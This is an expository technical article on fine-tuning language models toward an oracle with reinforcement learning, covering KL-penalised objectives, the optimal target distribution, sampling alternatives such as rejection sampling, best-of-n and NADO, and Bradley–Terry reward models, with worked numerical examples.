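# Fine-tuning language models toward an oracle with reinforcement learning: objectives, data, compute and reward design

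## Oracles, policies and the training pipeline

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training after the model's general training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning toward an oracle aims to make more of the model's outputs pass an outside judgment of quality. The oracle is the judge whose verdict is treated as final, whether a person, a rule checker, a suite of software tests or another model. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a procedure scores it numerically, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way on human preferences. Developers have since applied the method to mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer.

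### From tokens to whole outputs

Text enters a language model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes its output from these tokens using its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the general training stage, the model predicts the next token across a large text collection, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the process then repeats with fresh text.

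At every position the model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt, y for the output and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the output's tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Paris", then 0.5 to a full stop, then 0.9 to the marker that ends the output. The probability of that exact answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, the probabilities of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

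In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training. These terms fit language models a little loosely. In other settings, an action can affect the situation the agent faces next, as when a thermostat changes the temperature of a room. In the standard language-model setup, prompts come from a fixed set and an answer has no influence on the next prompt (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the model usually receives a single reward for the entire answer.

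A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name but then continues into unrelated web text, including a note on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops. The pretrained model already contained the fact, and fine-tuning changed which continuation was likely.

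### Three forms of oracle

The simplest oracle gives a yes or a no. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, define it as a function C(x, y) that equals 1 if output y has the required property for input x, and 0 otherwise. One of their oracles is a keyword checker, which tests whether all the required words appear in the text. Another is a classifier that predicts whether a translation is formal. An everyday example is the web form that accepts or refuses a new password. Meng and colleagues use such oracles to steer a model whose weights stay fixed, but the definition serves fine-tuning just as well. It also yields a natural measure of progress, the probability that a rollout passes:

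success rate = sum over all outputs y of p(y | x) × C(x, y)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because there are too many possible outputs to list. Sampling gives an estimate. For example, if 40 of 100 rollouts pass, the success rate is about 0.4.

A graded oracle returns a score r(x, y), which can distinguish between two outputs that would both pass a yes/no test. This matters for tasks such as summarising, where few answers are simply right or wrong.

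The oracle can also be a teacher model, usually a stronger or more specialised one. In what Lambert calls on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probability for every token in that answer. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. This feedback is much more detailed than one number per answer, but it measures agreement with the teacher, so it is only as good as the teacher. The two models also often have to divide text into the same tokens.

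An oracle may be unavailable during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) states the usual assumption for human preferences: a true reward exists, but nobody can access it directly, so developers train a substitute and hope that raising its score also raises the true reward. The substitute is a reward function, which is any procedure that scores outputs numerically during training. For a keyword requirement, the checker can be both oracle and reward function because, unlike a person, it can evaluate every rollout.

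### Why imitating good examples is not enough

The obvious alternative is to show the model good answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this: it takes example answers, usually written by people, and raises their probability. *Select and Improve* (2026) sets the two objectives side by side, and the contrast is plain in the notation, where π(y | x) is the policy's probability for output y:

- SFT maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over a fixed set of example pairs (x, y).
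- Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward R(x, y) over outputs y that the policy itself produces.

The SFT objective accounts for quality only through the choice of examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives several reasons why this objective is a poor proxy for what people want.

One problem is that maximum-likelihood training, the statistical name for this kind of fitting, treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose a human wrote "The meeting is on Tuesday". For the last word, one model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Tues" 0.4, while another gives "Tuesday" 0.6 and "Thursday" 0.4. The loss at that word is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, for both models, because it depends only on the probability of the word the human wrote. But when sampled, the second model would give the wrong day four times in ten, whereas the first would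 only abbreviate the right one.

Poor examples are another problem, because the objective rewards the model for putting probability on every human-written answer in the dataset, including careless ones. A model that avoided careless answers would have a higher loss. Filtering helps, but somebody has to judge the examples, and whoever does so is acting as an oracle.

Stiennon and colleagues also mention that the model's context shifts when it begins to generate. In SFT, the model predicts each token after a stretch of human text. In use, it predicts each token after its own earlier tokens, and an early mistake gives it a context unlike any in the training examples. Lambert uses a result from imitation learning in robotics and control to show how such errors can compound. If an imitator errs at a rate ε in the expert's situations, its total loss over L steps can grow as εL². Training on the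 learner's own situations, with corrections, can reduce this to εL. For an answer ten times as long, the loss would grow a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second. Lambert treats the result only as an analogy, because the theorem assumes discrete actions that are either right or wrong, while language models output probabilities.

Log-likelihood is a very well-supported objective for ordinary classification, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) lists its advantages, including statistical consistency and well-calibrated probabilities. But the arguments for these advantages assume training from scratch on simple tasks. SFT starts from a capable model and often uses long worked solutions in which only the final answer counts and the intermediate steps may be noisy.

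*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model on human preferences and then using reinforcement learning gives better results than fitting the policy to those preferences directly. The result is puzzling because passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy creates none. Of the explanations the paper examines, the best supported is that judging an output is often easier than producing one. A simple judge is easy to learn from the data, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that do well by some simple judge. If this is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as producing.

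*The Future of Facts* (2026) provides separate evidence that judging can come first. Models fine-tuned on invented facts could recognise a correct fact before they could state it, and at some points recognition was well above chance while production was near zero. The gap closed with more training for most models, but one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept it throughout. The training loss could fall steadily without revealing the gap. These results support the explanation of Swamy and colleagues, but they concern only recall of facts, so they don't settle whether it holds for summaries or conversation.

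Verma (2026) argues in *What Broke & Why* that a perfect imitator can at best match the demonstrator, whereas a policy trained on its own graded attempts is not limited to the demonstrator's level. In Verma's small-scale runs, however, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by only about two percentage points, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Training had mostly made the model's existing good answers more frequent, which is still useful because a user normally sees one answer, not the best of 64.

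### KL divergence

A policy optimized for reward without constraint may drift away from sensible language, so developers need to measure how far it has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2.

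Take a model that can open a letter in only two ways, "Dear" or "Hi". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training toward formality, the policy gives "Dear" 0.9 and "Hi" 0.1. Then:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, or about 0.53 bits.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging over the reference model's outputs and inverting the ratio gives about 0.51 nats for the same pair. The difference becomes important when one distribution gives an output almost no probability. If the reference model had given "Hi" a probability of only 0.01 and the policy moved to an even split, the divergence averaged over the policy's outputs would be about 1.61 nats. Lambert notes that the measure is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put very little. During reinforcement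 learning, developers typically subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence averaged over the human examples, with the policy's probability in the denominator. That average becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something people wrote. Training therefore pushes the policy to give some probability even to careless examples, which is the objection to imitation raised earlier.

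### One prompt through the pipeline

The usual pipeline is SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. For example, the task might be to summarise a short Reddit post printed by Stiennon and colleagues. In it, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He adds that he had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on actual dates.

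In SFT, the model trains on many posts paired with the summaries that their writers gave them. The writer's summary of this post begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could easily take to mean a first date since a break-up. Training still raises the probability of those words. People have to write or find the examples and filter them. Reddit users had already written these summaries, but for most tasks someone has to pay for the writing. SFT takes little computation, and training is stable because every token of every example provides a training signal. SFT also makes the later steps possible. Verma describes a search agent whose queries were so malformed before SFT that every rollout failed in the same way and received the same score, which left nothing to reinforce.

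The next step turns human judgment into a reward function. The SFT model writes several summaries of the post. Suppose one mentions that this is the man's first ever date and another leaves it out. A hired labeller reads both and picks the better one. The researchers then train a reward model on many such comparisons until it can predict the labeller's choice. Most of the expense comes from recruiting and instructing labellers, paying for their reading time, and checking that they apply the standard the researchers intended. Training the reward model adds some computation.

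In reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a post and writes a new summary (a rollout). The reward model scores the summary, the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score, and an update rule, usually a policy gradient method, makes the tokens of well-scored summaries more likely. The cycle then repeats with other posts. In the printed example, the RL-trained model's summary begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow", while the SFT model's summary omits that it is a first date. The researchers chose this post because it is short, so the example only illustrates the method and is not evidence of how well it works.

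This step needs no new human answers, but it takes a lot of computation. The policy must generate an entire answer before it can be scored, and the reward model and the reference model must then process the same text. Verma reports that, at scale, generating rollouts takes more computation than calculating the weight updates. Türkoğlu notes that in OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following work, reinforcement learning used far more computation than SFT but far less than pretraining. Developers must also design the reward, look for outputs that score well without being good, and run many trials before the final one. Lambert judges that developing a recipe usually takes much more computation than the last few runs.

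Later recipes rearrange these parts. Developers who have a program that checks answers can do without the reward model and its comparisons, and Verma often goes straight from a model that already follows instructions to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, went through two alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the developers of several more recent systems first train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then use them as teachers for one final model. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

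## The distribution that fine-tuning aims at

For any prompt, reward function and reference model, exactly one probability distribution over outputs maximizes the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A short formula gives this target distribution, so one can work out what a perfect training run would produce, and sometimes sample from the same distribution without any training.

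### The objective and its optimum

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an objective that later work adopted widely:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ)

Here ρ is the reference model, E[r(x, y)] is the policy's average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program subtracts β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) from the reward of each rollout.

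Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps outputs varied and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so a user who asked for ten story openings would get the same one ten times. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They concede that one might want only the best output for a summary or a translation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

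To find the optimum with the penalty, fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a sum over outputs, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Let Z be their actual sum, and divide by it to get π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting Zπ*(y) into the denominator gives:

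J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence vanishes only when π equals π*. The maximum is therefore β ln Z, and only π* reaches it. With the prompt restored:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Like the success rate, Z(x) is a sum over too many outputs to compute. But it cancels when one compares two outputs for the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation uses this cancellation to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

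Suppose a model can give only three outputs.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At β = 1 the unscaled weights are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, or about 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.4 under the reference model to 1.02, at a KL of 0.34 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.62 and the KL to 1.21 nats. A policy that always answered C would get the maximum reward of 2, with a KL of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Its objective at β = 1 would be about −0.3, below the reference model's 0.4.

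The formula multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(difference in reward / β). One extra point of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the odds unchanged, as does doubling both the rewards and β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs. For summarising news articles they set β to 0.1, so one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

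### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this view, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is variational inference, which searches the distributions that a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

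If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a judge approves output y, and β is 1, then π*(y) is exactly the probability that the reference model wrote y, given that the judge approved. For other rewards, exponentiating r(y) is a convention for turning it into evidence. Korbak and colleagues call this the standard choice but mention others.

This reading is useful because it separates the choice of a target from the work of approximating it. A fine-tuned model may write bad summaries because the reward favours them, in which case the target is wrong and more training will make the summaries worse. But if the target is fine and the policy is still far from it, more training should help.

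Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, and that it offers little help in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a chosen distance. A policy whose training stops early need not resemble π*, so the formula describes where training is heading better than it describes any particular trained model.

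### The target for a yes/no oracle

For a yes/no oracle C(y), let R be the reference model's success rate. The natural target is the distribution that never fails and otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference model. Meng and colleagues, whose keyword and formality checkers appeared in the previous section, give it as:

q*(y) = ρ(y) C(y) / R

It is the reference model with the failures deleted and everything else scaled up by 1/R. To see that it is the closest, take any distribution q that puts all its probability on passing outputs. For those outputs ρ(y) equals R q*(y), so:

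KL(q, ρ) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (R q*(y))] = KL(q, q*) − ln R

This is smallest when q equals q*, and the minimum is −ln R. (Meng and colleagues write the divergence in the opposite order. In that order it is infinite for every q that never fails, unless the reference model never fails either. The order used here is that of Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.)

If R is 0.001, the target lies −ln 0.001 = 6.9 nats from the reference model. This distance also determines the average number of samples needed to find a success. Each sample passes with probability R, so the average is 1/R = 1,000 samples, or about e^6.9. A batch of 1,000 samples still has a 37% chance of containing no success, and a 99% chance of at least one success requires about 4,600 samples.

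With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, π* multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, π* approaches q*, which deletes every failure. When R is 0.001, a β of 0.145 gives a pass rate of about one half, and a β of 0.087 gives 99%. Dymetman derives formulas of this kind so that developers can choose a pass rate and work back to β. But the same β gives very different pass rates on different prompts. At 0.145, π* passes 99% of the time on a prompt where R is 0.1, and only 0.1% of the time where R is one in a million.

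With no penalty, yes/no rewards don't determine a single best policy. A policy that always repeats one correct answer scores 1, and so does q*, which retains every correct answer the reference model could give. A very small β breaks the tie in favour of q*, but only if the network can represent q* exactly. Dymetman illustrates the difficulty with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and two imperfect policies. The first policy produces a valid output 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. The second produces a valid output 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one output. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second policy has the higher objective value. Dymetman argues that this is why reinforcement learning on yes/no rewards so often narrows a model's range of answers, a pattern that also appeared in Verma's runs. The example proves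 that this mechanism can operate, though other causes may contribute in large models.

### Maximising reward and matching a distribution

Because J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*), maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), which is an average over the policy's outputs. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and contrast it with distribution matching, which starts from an explicit target p and minimises KL(p, π), an average over the target's outputs.

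The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot fit the target exactly. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy only gives the first. KL(π, p) is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas KL(p, π) is infinite. Distribution matching therefore heavily penalizes a policy for missing any answer in the target, but it also tends to make an imperfect policy give some probability to poor outputs.

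Nobody can sample directly from the target, so Korbak and colleagues sample from a model and weight each output by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model. An output that is ten times as likely under the target as under the model gets ten times the weight of one that is equally likely under both. The method can also handle requirements that a reward on single outputs cannot express, such as that half of all generated biographies should mention a woman.

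They measured what they call catastrophic forgetting by distance from the original model and loss of variety in the text. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters to meet six yes/no requirements. The table gives the share of outputs that met each requirement and the KL from the original model in nats.

| Requirement | Reward alone | Reward with KL penalty | Distribution matching |
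|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 100%, 78 nats | 82%, 5.9 nats | 69%, 4.7 nats |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 100%, 117 nats | 68%, 6.0 nats | 77%, 7.5 nats |
| Contains a science word | 100%, 67 nats | 100%, 5.9 nats | 54%, 2.1 nats |
| Contains a politics word | 100%, 65 nats | 100%, 5.9 nats | 49%, 1.4 nats |
| Positive sentiment | 100%, 80 nats | 98%, 6.0 nats | 60%, 1.9 nats |
| Negative sentiment | 100%, 70 nats | 95%, 6.0 nats | 51%, 1.6 nats |

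Training on reward alone made the policy's text repetitive. In the "amazing" task, it produced strings such as "so amazing and amazing they so amazing". Both other methods prevented this. Distribution matching stayed closer to the original model in five of the six tasks, and its samples were usually slightly more varied, but it met the requirement less often in those five.

That makes the comparison hard to judge. The penalised runs adjusted β to hold the KL near 6 nats, so the experimenters had largely chosen how far those models moved from the original. On the science task, both policies moved further than their pass rates required. The original model used a science word in 6% of its outputs, so keeping only those outputs would give a 100% pass rate at a KL of −ln 0.06, or 2.8 nats. The penalised policy reached 100% at twice that KL. The matching policy had a KL of 2.1 nats and a 54% pass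 rate, for which about 0.9 nats would have been enough. The experiment also didn't test whether the models had lost knowledge or skills, which is what "forgetting" would suggest to most readers.

Later work on reasoning supports the claim about variety. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to write mathematical proofs for Lean, a proof-checking program. Their target was q*, and a parameter α moved the training objective between the two directions of KL. Of the methods compared, training with low values of α gave the best chance of at least one valid proof in 256 attempts. Values near 1 gave the best chance on a single attempt. Dymetman co-wrote all three of these papers, so they are not independent evidence.

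Two other papers reach similar conclusions with different methods. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps the reward but reverses the order of the KL penalty, averaging over the reference model's outputs. In effect, the policy must keep reproducing examples from the reference model. Policies trained with the reversed penalty retained several styles of solution, whereas those trained with the usual order settled on one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that computing KL(p, π) exactly is infeasible, and instead matches the policy to a target defined over a small group of sampled answers to each prompt.

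### Sampling from the target without training

Because the target depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, one can try to sample from it directly without changing the weights. The simplest way is rejection sampling. For a yes/no oracle, the program samples from the reference model until an output passes. Accepted outputs follow q* exactly, and each takes 1/R samples on average.

Rejection sampling also works for graded rewards that have a known maximum. The program accepts each output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). In the three-output example at β = 1, it would always accept C, accept B 37% of the time and accept A 14% of the time. This takes 3.7 samples per accepted output on average, or 7.1 at β = 0.5. Real language models need far more samples, because the best possible output may be extremely rare.

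Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of outputs, n, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers long treated the KL between the resulting distribution and the reference model as equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good one certain, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the same one would hardly ever appear twice among the n samples. This is often true of long texts, but less often of short answers.

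Beirami and colleagues also show that an output chosen this way beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 samples. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, so most of the gain comes from the first few samples.

Best-of-n can come close to sampling from π*, but does not match it exactly. In the three-output example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34. Its average reward is 1.10 at a KL of 0.47 nats, and the highest possible at that KL is about 1.15. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning. This may be partly because trained policies do not fully reach their target distribution.

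The direction of the divergence matters here too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence by n − 1 − ln n when averaging over the reference model's outputs. For n = 16, this bound is 12 nats, compared with 1.8 when averaging over best-of-16 outputs. It is larger because best-of-16 almost never returns an output that the reward function ranks low, even if the reference model often produces it.

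### Guiding each token

Rejection sampling and best-of-n both generate whole outputs and then throw most of them away. The method of Meng and colleagues, called NADO (neurally-decomposed oracle), steers the model while it writes. Let R(x, y≤i) be the probability that an output passes if the reference model completes it from the first i tokens. The target distribution for the next token is then:

q*(yᵢ | x, y<i) = ρ(yᵢ | x, y<i) × R(x, y≤i) / R(x, y≤i−1)

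Suppose the text so far has a 10% chance of ending in a pass. One candidate for the next token has a reference probability of 0.2 and would raise that chance to 40%, so its new probability is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.8. The only other candidate has a reference probability of 0.8 and would lower the chance to 2.5%, so its new probability is 0.2. If we multiply the new probabilities of all the tokens in an output, the intermediate R values cancel and leave ρ(y) C(y) / R, the same q* as before.

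Nobody can compute R(x, y≤i) exactly, so Meng and colleagues train a small auxiliary network, Rθ, to estimate it. They sample outputs from the base model (the reference model here) and let the oracle label each one as a pass or a failure. The network then learns to predict the final label from every prefix. The loss for one output is:

L = Σᵢ CE(Rθ(x, y≤i), C(x, y)) + λ L_reg

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes/no label. The second term, L_reg, penalises differences between the estimated chance of success at one position and the average estimate after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL from q* to the guided distribution is below (2L + 2) ln δ for an output of L tokens. If the estimates are also perfectly consistent, the bound falls to 2 ln δ at any length. With errors of up to 10%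 and 50 tokens, consistency lowers the bound from 9.7 nats to 0.19.

Meng and colleagues tested NADO on CommonGen, a task in which the model must write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. A fine-tuned GPT-2 Large used 87% of the required words. With NADO it used 97%, and its BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, rose from 23.5 to 30.8. In a harder test, where only the auxiliary network saw the required words, NADO raised the share of required words used from 8.5% to 96%. Training required a warm-up phase and samples from a partly trained guide, because the base model alone produced too few successes to learn from. On a three-point scale, human raters gave NADO's sentences 2.47 overall, against 2.37 for the baseline and 2.56 for human references.

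With an auxiliary network trained on 80,000 sampled translations, NADO raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.53 and BLEU from 17.0 to 21.0 in translation from informal Spanish into formal English. Some of the gain came from removing words such as "uh" and "gonna". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the auxiliary network may exploit superficial features of the formality classifier. In that case, NADO would be approaching the distribution that the oracle defines, but the oracle would be a poor measure of formality.

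Each token requires a pass through both the base model and the auxiliary network. Since the auxiliary network is usually much smaller, the total compute is at most twice that of a base-model pass.

A related method works even when the developer cannot see the model's token probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 attempts at a multi-step task in parallel. A small trained network estimated how promising each unfinished attempt was, and the program dropped weak attempts and copied strong ones. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.62 with best-of-15 to 0.67. On TextCraft, a crafting game, it lowered GPT-5.1's score from 0.89 to 0.79. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the small network has little to learn from such a strong model, so the program sometimes discards good attempts.

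### When sampling is cheaper than training

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, while sampling methods take extra compute for every output, so the choice depends on how many outputs the developer needs and how rare successes are. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main policies on 2 million rollouts. We can use that figure to compare the methods if we ignore the compute for weight updates and assume that the trained policy always passes. If R is 0.25, rejection sampling needs three extra samples per output, so fine-tuning takes less compute overall after about 670,000 outputs. If R is 0.001, that point comes after about 2,000 outputs. NADO adds at most the compute of one ordinary output each time. With 80,000 samples to train its guide, it would take less total compute than fine-tuning for at least the first 1.9 million outputs.

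Other constraints can matter more than this arithmetic. Rejection sampling and best-of-n need a judge for every output at the time of use, which is easy if the judge is a keyword checker but impractical if it is a person. NADO needs the oracle only while training its guide, but it also needs the base model's token probabilities. Hwang and colleagues ran their method on a workstation with two graphics processors, whereas their reinforcement-learning comparison required eight data-centre processors. However, when both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, their method needed 25 parallel attempts per task to outperform the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

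### How close training comes to the target

Ziegler and colleagues tested how close reinforcement learning gets to π* in a setting where they knew the reward exactly. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and defined the reward as the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books, adding 24 tokens to each. They also used the classifier in place of a human labeller, always choosing the continuation with the highest reward from each set.

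The researchers first tested how many judgments a reward model needs. They trained some policies directly on the classifier's score and others on a reward model that had learned only from a limited number of the mock labeller's choices. They held the KL near 8 nats and repeated each run with five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the labeller, policies trained on the reward model did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster early in training.

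In the second part, they compared the trained policies with the optimum. Because they knew the reward function, they could estimate the expected reward of π* by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million rollouts, the policies still earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. The policies' reward kept rising at larger divergences, but the researchers had no estimate of the optimum to compare it with, because reweighting works only if the reference model sometimes produces outputs that are likely under π*. The number of samples required grows roughly as e to the power of the KL, which is about 3,000 per prompt at 8 nats and more than 3 million at 15 nats.

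The mock labeller's choices were always consistent, which made them much easier to learn from than a person's. When the authors chose the best of four real continuations for sentiment or summary quality, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The known reward was also a poor substitute for human preferences. In a later comparison, labellers preferred a policy trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier in 77% of cases.

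## Turning the oracle into a reward function

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every rollout, and people cannot supply rewards at that rate. Stiennon and colleagues trained each of their main summarisation policies on 1 million rollouts. Their labellers spent thousands of hours on a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, and judging every rollout of a single run would have taken about 15 times as many judgments. Training the larger policy would also have stopped almost 4,000 times while people read summaries, because it processed its rollouts in batches of 256.

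A reward function therefore has to replace the person. The simplest kind is a fixed formula. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When both summaries came from supervised models, ROUGE matched the labeller's choice about 57% of the time. When both came from policies trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance, at about 50%. On those pairs, reward models trained on the labellers' comparisons still matched the labeller's choice 62% of the time.

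### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison records which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. To get scores from such records, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l at exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_w) leaves σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

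loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the output the labeller preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. If the reward gap is 1, the predicted preference for y_w is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart.

| Reward gap | Predicted preference for y_w | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
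| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If 73% of labellers prefer one summary to another, the average loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is about 1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one summary over the other, which can differ from how much better it is. Correcting a misspelt name might win nearly every comparison and produce a large gap, while two summaries with very different merits might split the labellers evenly and produce no gap.

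Reinforcement learning then magnifies these gaps. At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an output's odds over another in the target distribution by about 485 million, so a preference that a quarter of labellers would dispute becomes nearly certain.

Some developers also ask labellers how strong their preference is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside σ, so a strong preference required a wider gap to reach the same loss. According to the online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

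The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, so it can already process the prompt and the output. A language model's final layer turns its internal representation of the text into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that produces a single number for the whole output. The new layer's weights start at random values, and Stiennon and colleagues found that these values and the order of the data both affected the result. They trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

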